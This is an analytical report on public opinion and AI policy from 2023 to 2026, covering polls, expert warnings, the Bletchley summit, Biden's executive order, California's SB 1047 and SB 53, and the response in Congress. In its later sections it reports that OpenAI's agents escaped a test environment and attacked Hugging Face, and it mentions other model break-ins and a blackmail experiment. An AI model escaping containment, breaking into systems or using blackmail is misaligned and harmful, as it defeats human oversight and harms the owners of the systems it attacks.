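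It is harder to know how much of this is opposition to AI. CBS found that views of data centres were connected to views of AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their anger about energy prices. He may be right, but his group benefits if people see the vote as a verdict on AI. Pollsters could test this by asking half of a sample about data centres and the other half about AI systems. Legislators often misjudge what their voters think, so a poll that separated the two would be more useful to them than another that asked about both in one question.

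### Concern was already high in 2023

The 2026 figures for concern look less dramatic when compared with those from July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. It found that 62% were mostly or somewhat concerned about AI and 21% were mostly or somewhat excited, while 72% wanted to slow AI's development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Legislators who were waiting for the public to become worried before acting therefore had no reason to wait after that summer.

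People in other countries also worried about AI but gave it low priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, but only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

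Axios also mentions a survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws on the use of AI, and a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought regulation necessary. However, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was only 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom, compared with 86% in China.

| What the poll measured | When and where | Result | Reported by |
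|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | July 2023, US | 62% concerned, 21% excited | Axios |
| Concern | September 2026, US | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Labow |
| Support for regulation | February–March 2026, US | 65% say government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Salience, by ranking problems | June 2025, five countries | AI below war, climate change and unemployment | Trippenbach and colleagues |
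| Salience, by naming one issue | October 2026, US | 3% name AI data centres | Reason |
| Salience, by rating an issue | November 2026, US | 56% call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor | The Free Press Journal |

### What people fear

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about specific risks of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction came last, but a third of respondents still called the risk high.

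In the 2023 poll, about three in four voters in both parties thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That question was about whether the threat is possible, while the "high risk" question was about whether it is likely, so the lower figure of a third doesn't show that fear of extinction has since fallen by half.

People have worried for years about losing jobs to AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025, 71% feared that AI would put many people permanently out of work, as Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports. The CBS poll of September 2026 found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Worrying about jobs may make people worry about AI's other effects, or some people may be more pessimistic about AI in general.

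In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of respondents also worried about AI's demand for electricity. Concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the following year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

In the five-country survey, 52% of parents were worried about their children making friends with an AI, and 69% about their children having a romantic relationship with one. Among all respondents, slightly more were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%). The survey took place before widespread news coverage of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

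The public also worries about deception, but mostly by people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% feared that foreign rivals would cause political chaos, for instance with fake videos. Many people also fear losing control of AI. CBS found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though even more worry about people using the models to harm others. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

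These fears only partly match safety research. Hacking is the closest match, since evaluators test models for it and models attacked real systems in 2026. Human control is a looser match. A researcher studying misalignment might ask whether a model hides its aims from testers, while a truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press brought up *The Terminator* and said his main concern was losing his own job. Biological weapons, the subject of the trials with novices, do not appear in the ABC poll's results. Much of what worries people most, such as unemployment and electricity bills, is a matter for economists and energy regulators.

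Officials who respond to these fears may therefore do little about the dangers that safety researchers describe. A moratorium on data centres would please many voters and might slow AI development, but it would not require anyone to test a model. Some analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expected developers to move projects to other states.

### Experts are more optimistic than the public

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions, and it published the comparison in April 2025. Among the public, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. The public was also more likely to think AI would lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

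The way Pew chose its experts probably explains part of this gap. It looked for people living in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them in 2023 and 2024. Many presenters at these conferences build AI systems for a living and have reason to think well of them. An economist who studies unemployment or a doctor who treats teenagers addicted to chatbots would rarely appear on the list. Pew warned that the sample did not represent all AI experts.

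Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the 2023 poll also appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people more cautious, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

Although the experts in Pew's study were optimistic about AI's benefits, they largely agreed with the public on regulation. About 56% of the experts and 58% of the public were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. A legislator who votes for stricter rules could therefore be following either group.

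### What changes people's minds

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract the public from existing harms, such as biased decisions and false news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then rated their concern about different problems.

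Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained a much greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to ordinary readers, because the experiments were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. But participants could worry about both at once, while parliaments have limited time for debates and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Extinction could still crowd out other problems there.

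A much smaller study found bigger changes after a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 audience members' estimates, before and after the event, of how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

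The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This fits the experiment in which machine-learning researchers barely changed their views after short readings on AI risk, although ten people are too few to show a pattern.

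This audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book on human extinction, and its median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The comparison leaves out about half of those who attended. The study had no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and people may have felt pressure to agree with an argument they had just heard. The researchers also didn't ask them again a month later. The study shows that a persuasive talk can change the views of interested newcomers for at least an hour, but not that it would do the same for voters in general.

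Campaigners who want people to act on AI risk, as well as believe in it, have to choose which danger to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

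Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025. *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, did draw a large audience in 1983, but they reply that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and knew what a destroyed city looked like.

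The test cannot show that messages about extinction fail. Respondents picked a worst message each time they picked a best, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have persuaded them. The test had no control group that saw no message, and it didn't ask anyone to sign or send anything. With only three messages per theme, one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of six, although the paper's abstract says it came last in every demographic group.

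In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, so even the most compelling message might not lead them to contact a legislator.

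## What did expert warnings achieve while few voters followed AI?

Between 2023 and 2025, expert warnings helped produce a British testing institute, a US executive order and a California law on frontier models. None of these measures stopped a company from building a model. The warnings seem to have had most effect where officials already wanted to act and the companies could accept the result. The US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1, but more because of concerns about child safety and states' rights than because of AI safety research.

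### What the experts asked for in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. No laboratory paused. Timnit Gebru and other researchers who study the harms of existing systems objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while workers and minorities were already suffering. About two weeks after the letter, reporters asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be", according to Fortune (2023).

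The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in its statement of 30 May. The single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the Herald quoted one dissenter, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, who said that the story of superintelligent AI was compelling because Hollywood had made it familiar, "but it is nonetheless false".

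Senators heard less of this disagreement. Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the three witnesses at the Senate hearing of 25 July, had all signed the May statement. In *Written Testimony*, Russell warned that nobody knew how to control artificial general intelligence, and that achieving it could lead to human extinction. He wanted regulators to take systems off the market if they broke basic safety rules. Amodei asked for compulsory tests before release and for money to improve the tests. He also said that Anthropic had privately briefed several US officials on its biological weapons research, and that all of them found the results disquieting.

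Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. That September he and the Republican Josh Hawley published a plan to license developers of advanced AI. The Senate hearings led to attention, public statements and this proposal, but Congress never passed it. AI still ranked low among voters' concerns, so a senator risked little by letting the plan drop.

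### How the warnings reached Downing Street

The British government changed its tone within weeks. Its white paper on AI, published in late March, described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". By the end of May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

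Sunak traces the Bletchley summit to a private meeting held before the extinction statement came out. The government's record, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), shows that he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the Tools and Weapons podcast, he recalls them telling him that their models were improving faster than they had expected and that new risks would arrive while he was in office. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this." Some officials doubted that they could organise a world summit in six months, but he announced it in June.

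Sunak's account is unusually direct evidence that expert warnings can influence policymakers, because politicians rarely name the conversation that changed their minds. But he gave it about three years later, to the president of Microsoft, and he now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. The British effort had also begun before that meeting. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* dates the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute to April. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped to design it that spring, according to TIME.

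In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) read out the public statement's sentence on extinction, though if his memory is right, the statement had not given him the idea for the summit. He argued that leaders had to take such a danger seriously when the biggest developers were themselves warning of it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He announced the AI Safety Institute but declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Sunak thus treated the experts' uncertainty as a reason both to pay for testing and to put off legislation.

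Voters had little to do with Sunak's response to the expert warnings. He told them that the extreme risks were nothing to lose sleep over, which suggests he wasn't answering a public demand. However, he promised them "peace of mind" three times in the same speech, so he probably expected some anxiety. In an interview with Elliott (2026), *Rishi Sunak On AI*, he regretted not having "spoken to the country more" about AI while he was prime minister.

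The summit's organisers made agreement easier by defining safety broadly. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Clifford told MPs that misinformation, electoral interference and unacceptable bias all counted as safety issues, and that many of these were existing risks that AI made worse. Companies also agreed to let government institutes test models before release. Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023), but the testing was voluntary.

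The British institute, AISI, survived a change of government in 2024 and now lists Henry de Zoete, who used to advise the prime minister on AI, as its director. It is hard to place on the scale of policy response because it has staff and public money but cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The diplomacy has been less durable. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the declaration from the third summit, held in Paris in early 2025.

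### What went into Biden's executive order

The US executive order of October 2023 was binding, and few potential opponents fought it at first. Fortune (2023) found that reactions from AI experts and industry were largely positive, and OpenAI thanked President Biden. The strongest pressure came from his allies in labour and civil rights groups, who wanted the order to address discrimination and other present harms.

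First-hand accounts of how the order came about mention many experts but hardly any mention of the two public letters appears in them. In a WIRED interview reproduced by Ben's Bites, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, describes showing him ChatGPT on a laptop in March. Her team had it explain an old lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey as if to a first grader, draft a Supreme Court brief about the case, and turn it into a song in the style of Bruce Springsteen. She said the president's "sense of urgency" changed in that period.

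Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work, had his own sources. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* recounts a visit from Tristan Harris and two colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up. They told him that new tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed had put AI on a list of technology problems in early 2021 and believed Washington had acted too late on social media. He worried about home-made biological weapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

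Boak and O'Brien (2023) give a similar picture of Biden in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, his science advisory council had discussed AI at two meetings, and he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. They report that he gave priority to labelling AI-generated content because of the possibility of false images. Many voters shared this fear, but he seems to have got it from demonstrations and advisers, since nobody describes him reading polls.

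Specialists in catastrophic risk had more influence over one part of the order, the duty to report safety tests. This duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. That December, Politico reported that the research organisation RAND had played a central part in these requirements. This is better evidence of influence than a quotation in a speech, because such a threshold has to come from somebody who works on the subject.

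Even this part of the order was weaker than it sounded. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bourgon (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written statement* that the order required companies to report the evaluations they ran, but did not clearly require them to run any. If companies only had to report, they could avoid disclosing awkward results by testing less.

Agencies reported on their early work to the White House after three months (White House (2024)), and Prabhakar said they had met every 90-day deadline. But in July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. By then the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but not finalised it. Trump could end the order alone because Congress had not acted.

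### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

ChatGPT may have caused both the warnings and the policies. It came out in November 2022 and quickly became one of the most popular products ever released. It alarmed researchers, gave politicians a reason to meet the heads of AI companies, and showed ministers without technical training what the technology could do. Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, places the Downing Street meeting after ChatGPT's "blockbuster release", and WIRED's introduction to the Prabhakar interview directly attributes the executive order to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT did cause both, governments might have done much the same without any letter.

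Prabhakar's demonstration took place shortly after a medal ceremony on 21 March, within days of the pause letter, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. The content of the policies is better evidence. A politician who had only played with a chatbot would probably worry about fakes, cheating and jobs, and much of the US order dealt with subjects like these. Such a politician would be less likely to think of testing unreleased models for help with biological weapons, as the British institute does. Specialists had been asking for such tests, so they probably influenced the form of the response even if ChatGPT determined its date.

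France offers a rough comparison with Britain. People in France could use ChatGPT too, but in late 2023 their government was resisting strict EU rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect the French start-up Mistral. Public access to ChatGPT was therefore not enough to make a government cautious. But Britain differed from France in more than the advice its leaders heard. It also had Google DeepMind in London and, having left the EU, was looking for an international role.

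### Why California rejected one bill and accepted another

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in its favour. Its opponents included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on computer vision. Li argued that the bill would harm universities, small companies and developers who release their models openly. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

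The bill did well in polls by the AI Policy Institute. A survey for the state's chamber of commerce found more opposition than support, but the survey described the bill as a burden on start-ups. Few voters were following it closely enough to have a firm view. Both chambers passed it by large margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's veto message rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so might give the public false confidence while smaller models did harm. He asked a group of experts to advise on something better and chose Li, who had opposed the bill, as one of its three leaders. He may have wanted her advice, but he was also borrowing her authority.

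In June 2025, the working group recommended that companies publish their safety practices and report incidents, that outsiders assess models, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Its report took no side on particular bills and did not try to settle how likely a catastrophe was. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

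| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Before release | Take reasonable care; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
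| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Expert agreement is the weakest explanation for the different outcomes. Hinton and LeCun disagreed as much about catastrophic risk in 2025 as in 2024. The working group showed that people with different views of the danger could support disclosure, which gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign. But it also recommended outside assessment, which would have cost the companies more than disclosure, and legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

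The change in the bill explains more. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's stated objection to regulating models by size applied to it almost as much as to the earlier bill. But it dropped the duties that would have exposed a company to large penalties or delayed a release.

Industry positions changed too, partly because the bill had changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its larger rivals fought it less fiercely than SB 1047, though some trade groups still opposed it. Companies already knew much of what it required. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, which followed Bletchley, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's new code of practice called for similar documents. The 2023 warnings may therefore have contributed to SB 53 indirectly, by starting the summits at which companies voluntarily accepted duties that California later made compulsory. This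 fits Culpepper's argument that governments act on issues few voters follow when business can accept the remedy.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It reached the fourth step of policy response two years after the federal order did, and a governor cannot repeal it alone.

### What 99 senators voted for

In May 2025, while California's experts were finishing their report, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have made it irrelevant by stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

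Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the pivotal opponent. Her state had passed a law to stop AI companies from copying musicians' voices, and she had long campaigned for rules to protect children online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Child safety groups objected that the exemptions would not apply to laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying the moratorium could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

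The senators were bargaining over protections for children and musicians. Their failed compromise exempted laws on those subjects but not laws on catastrophic risk. Seventeen Republican governors had written to defend the states' right to legislate, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing consumer protections. Safety research was also publicly available. Amodei had opened a *New York Times* article against the moratorium with the blackmail experiment, and Jack Clark described the same experiment to a House committee six days before the vote. But neither the article nor the testimony seems to have supplied the main arguments in the Senate.

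Uncertainty about advanced AI played some part in opposition to the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, had voted for the budget bill without noticing that it contained the moratorium. She turned against it because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. A researcher might give the same reason, though Greene combined it with an argument about states' rights.

The 99 to 1 vote also exaggerates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who favoured a moratorium had no reason to vote with the losing side, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Such near-unanimity is still unusual for AI. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) examined 32 state votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022 and found that the votes became more partisan over time, with Democrats more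 likely to support consumer protection. The moratorium instead raised the question of who may legislate, so a Democrat who wanted strict state laws and a Republican who didn't want Washington to interfere with Tennessee's laws could vote the same way.

The vote blocked a rule without creating a new one. It kept state laws enforceable, which let SB 53 go ahead. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the states' victory was less secure than it looked from the vote count.

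### Did donors manufacture the concern?

Critics say that the experts in these episodes had a voice out of proportion to their numbers because a few rich people funded them. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* says "a small army" of effective altruists, members of a movement backed by technology billionaires, was dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, the year of the executive order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, called the network a "doomer industrial complex".

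Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that much of its work is based on the belief that technology has greatly improved people's lives. It also said that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses unprecedented risks. Congressional offices interviewed the fellows and chose whom to take.

One part of the charge is the claim that the concern is fake, which the record does not support. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and many researchers without Open Philanthropy funding report substantial worry in surveys, though Open Philanthropy has paid for some of those surveys. RAND accepted Open Philanthropy's money and then published a study that found no significant uplift from chatbots, a result that would not have served a donor who wanted alarm.

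The other claim, that money affected which experts officials met, is much more plausible. A ministry or Senate office with no AI specialist of its own will listen to one provided for free. When one donor supports several of the organisations giving advice, their agreement is also weaker evidence, just as signatures are when the signatories learned from one another. But "dominating" is too strong a word for an executive order that gave so much space to fraud, discrimination and workers' rights.

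The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, makes a related complaint from the left. It argues that existential risk became the main concern in 2023 and drew attention away from harms companies were already causing and laws governments could already enforce. Britain fits this complaint better than the United States, because Sunak's government focused on testing future models and passed no AI law, while Biden's order covered both kinds of harm.

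### Did companies use the warnings to write their own rules?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that regulation was essential and suggested a licensing agency. Ng and LeCun accused the leading laboratories of using fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden smaller rivals and developers of open models. A company with hundreds of lawyers can get a licence more easily than a small one can. Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, shortly after SB 53 became law.

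OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, even though it applied only to very expensive models. This counts against the idea that companies simply wanted regulation as a barrier to rivals. AI Now points out that within fifteen months, Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision. That counts against the theory that he wanted strict rules all along, but it fits a milder version in which companies praise regulation in general and resist any rule that would burden them much. The warnings of 2023 brought the companies invitations to Downing Street and the White House, where they helped work out voluntary commitments that they could easily meet.

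Anthropic replied to Sacks that SB 53 could hardly be a plot against start-ups, because it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a fair answer about that law. But Anthropic had also said that it already did most of what SB 53 requires, so its endorsement committed it to little new and is weak evidence of its motives. Its public opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of sincerity, because it put the company at odds with an administration that buys AI and controls chip exports.

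## What changed when AI incidents and insider warnings reached a mass audience?

In the second half of 2026, many more members of Congress called for action on dangerous AI, but by early December they had not passed a law. The calls surged in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. July's disclosure of an attack by OpenAI's agents and the technical reports in August had drawn a smaller response. The attack probably made the warning more believable, and an election eight weeks away gave politicians a reason to take it up.

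### From June to August

Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law in 2026 even before the attack. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, touring the Capitol in June to promote federal rules, including mandatory reviews of new models. President Trump had just signed an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review a model before release. A reporter asked Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, whether Congress could pass something that year, and she replied, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November election, when they might control Congress.

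On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for storing and sharing AI code. Members of the House proposed two bills within two days, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). One, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down. The other, from a bipartisan group of six, would have independent auditors check the security of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, who had already proposed that government agencies test models before release, said the attack showed why they should.

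The attack therefore led almost at once to proposals, the third step of policy response, but only from a handful of legislators. In early August the White House introduced a voluntary security review for new models, which may have resulted more from the June order than from the attack. The government did not publish the review's terms, and IAPP reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to.

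The technical reports came out on 26 August. The evaluator METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The following week, Lieu and another House Democrat discussed a special committee on AI with their party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, but lawmakers did not rush to introduce new bills.

### The resignation and the week after it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he had quit. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By 13 September his posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Few warnings about AI have probably reached so many people so quickly, though view counts don't show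 how many different people, or how many voters, saw the posts.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a committee devoted to AI. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Senator Josh Hawley told Altman his subcommittee was investigating the July attack, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask for information about it.

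On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow the development of more capable models. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Two days later the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier models, the threat of cyberattacks and China's access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. House Democrats met privately on 15 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing with experts for the next day.

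Also on 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked congressional leaders to advance legislation urgently. In their letter, quoted by Common Dreams, they treated the attack on Hugging Face as the turning point and called such incidents "warning shots".

The main proposals differed in whom they would trust to decide that a model was dangerous.

| Proposal | Leading supporters | What it would do |
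|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Senate draft | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz and Thune (Republicans) | Let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors; block some state laws |
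| Testing bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |

Coxon's resignation seems to have brought supporters and publicity to plans that already existed, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) notes that the draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune built on a bill that Klobuchar and Thune had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Lieu's bill and the idea of a special committee were also older than the resignation. IAPP repeats a claim by people close to the Senate talks that the resignation largely motivated the draft, but that is probably too strong. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane,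 also spoke of a policy window on 9 September: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

### Why did a resignation have more effect than an attack?

The August reports appeared while Congress was in recess, but recess does not explain the difference, because Coxon's posts also appeared during the recess and members responded to them from home.

Insider warnings were not new either. Bengio and Russell had testified to the Senate in 2023, although a policy consultant told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Hindustan Times carried, that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Leike and Ilya Sutskever among those who had given similar warnings, and all three were far better known than Coxon. If a messenger's standing mattered most,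 Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 should have had the larger effect.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by quitting after four months, since staff receive them only after six, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Earlier researchers who quit over safety had typically waited until their shares vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, though, so he still stood to gain from the industry's success. The sacrifice made him look sincere, but he told interviewers that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so his warning was about where competition would lead.

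His language was easier to repeat than a technical report. Readers need some background to understand why it matters that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack, but none to understand "kill us all". The legislators who signed the 16 September letter still cited the attack as their evidence. Perhaps an event that has already happened is safer to use than a prediction of extinction, even if the prediction gets attention.

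Confirmation from colleagues probably mattered more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after Coxon posted it, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and another current employee, Samuel Marks, said it could happen in the next few years. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Their statements made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, although, as colleagues, they were not independent witnesses.

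The warning also came after months of worrying news. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes Coxon as having "lit a match" to developments that had not individually captured the world's attention. That same week, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. When Leike resigned in 2024, nobody could point to such a case. On this explanation, the attack did have a large effect, but it was delayed.

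The approaching election also helped, especially among Democrats. Several told Solender that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won, which let them criticise Republicans without agreeing on a bill. By contrast, a legislator who spoke up in July did so more than three months before anyone voted.

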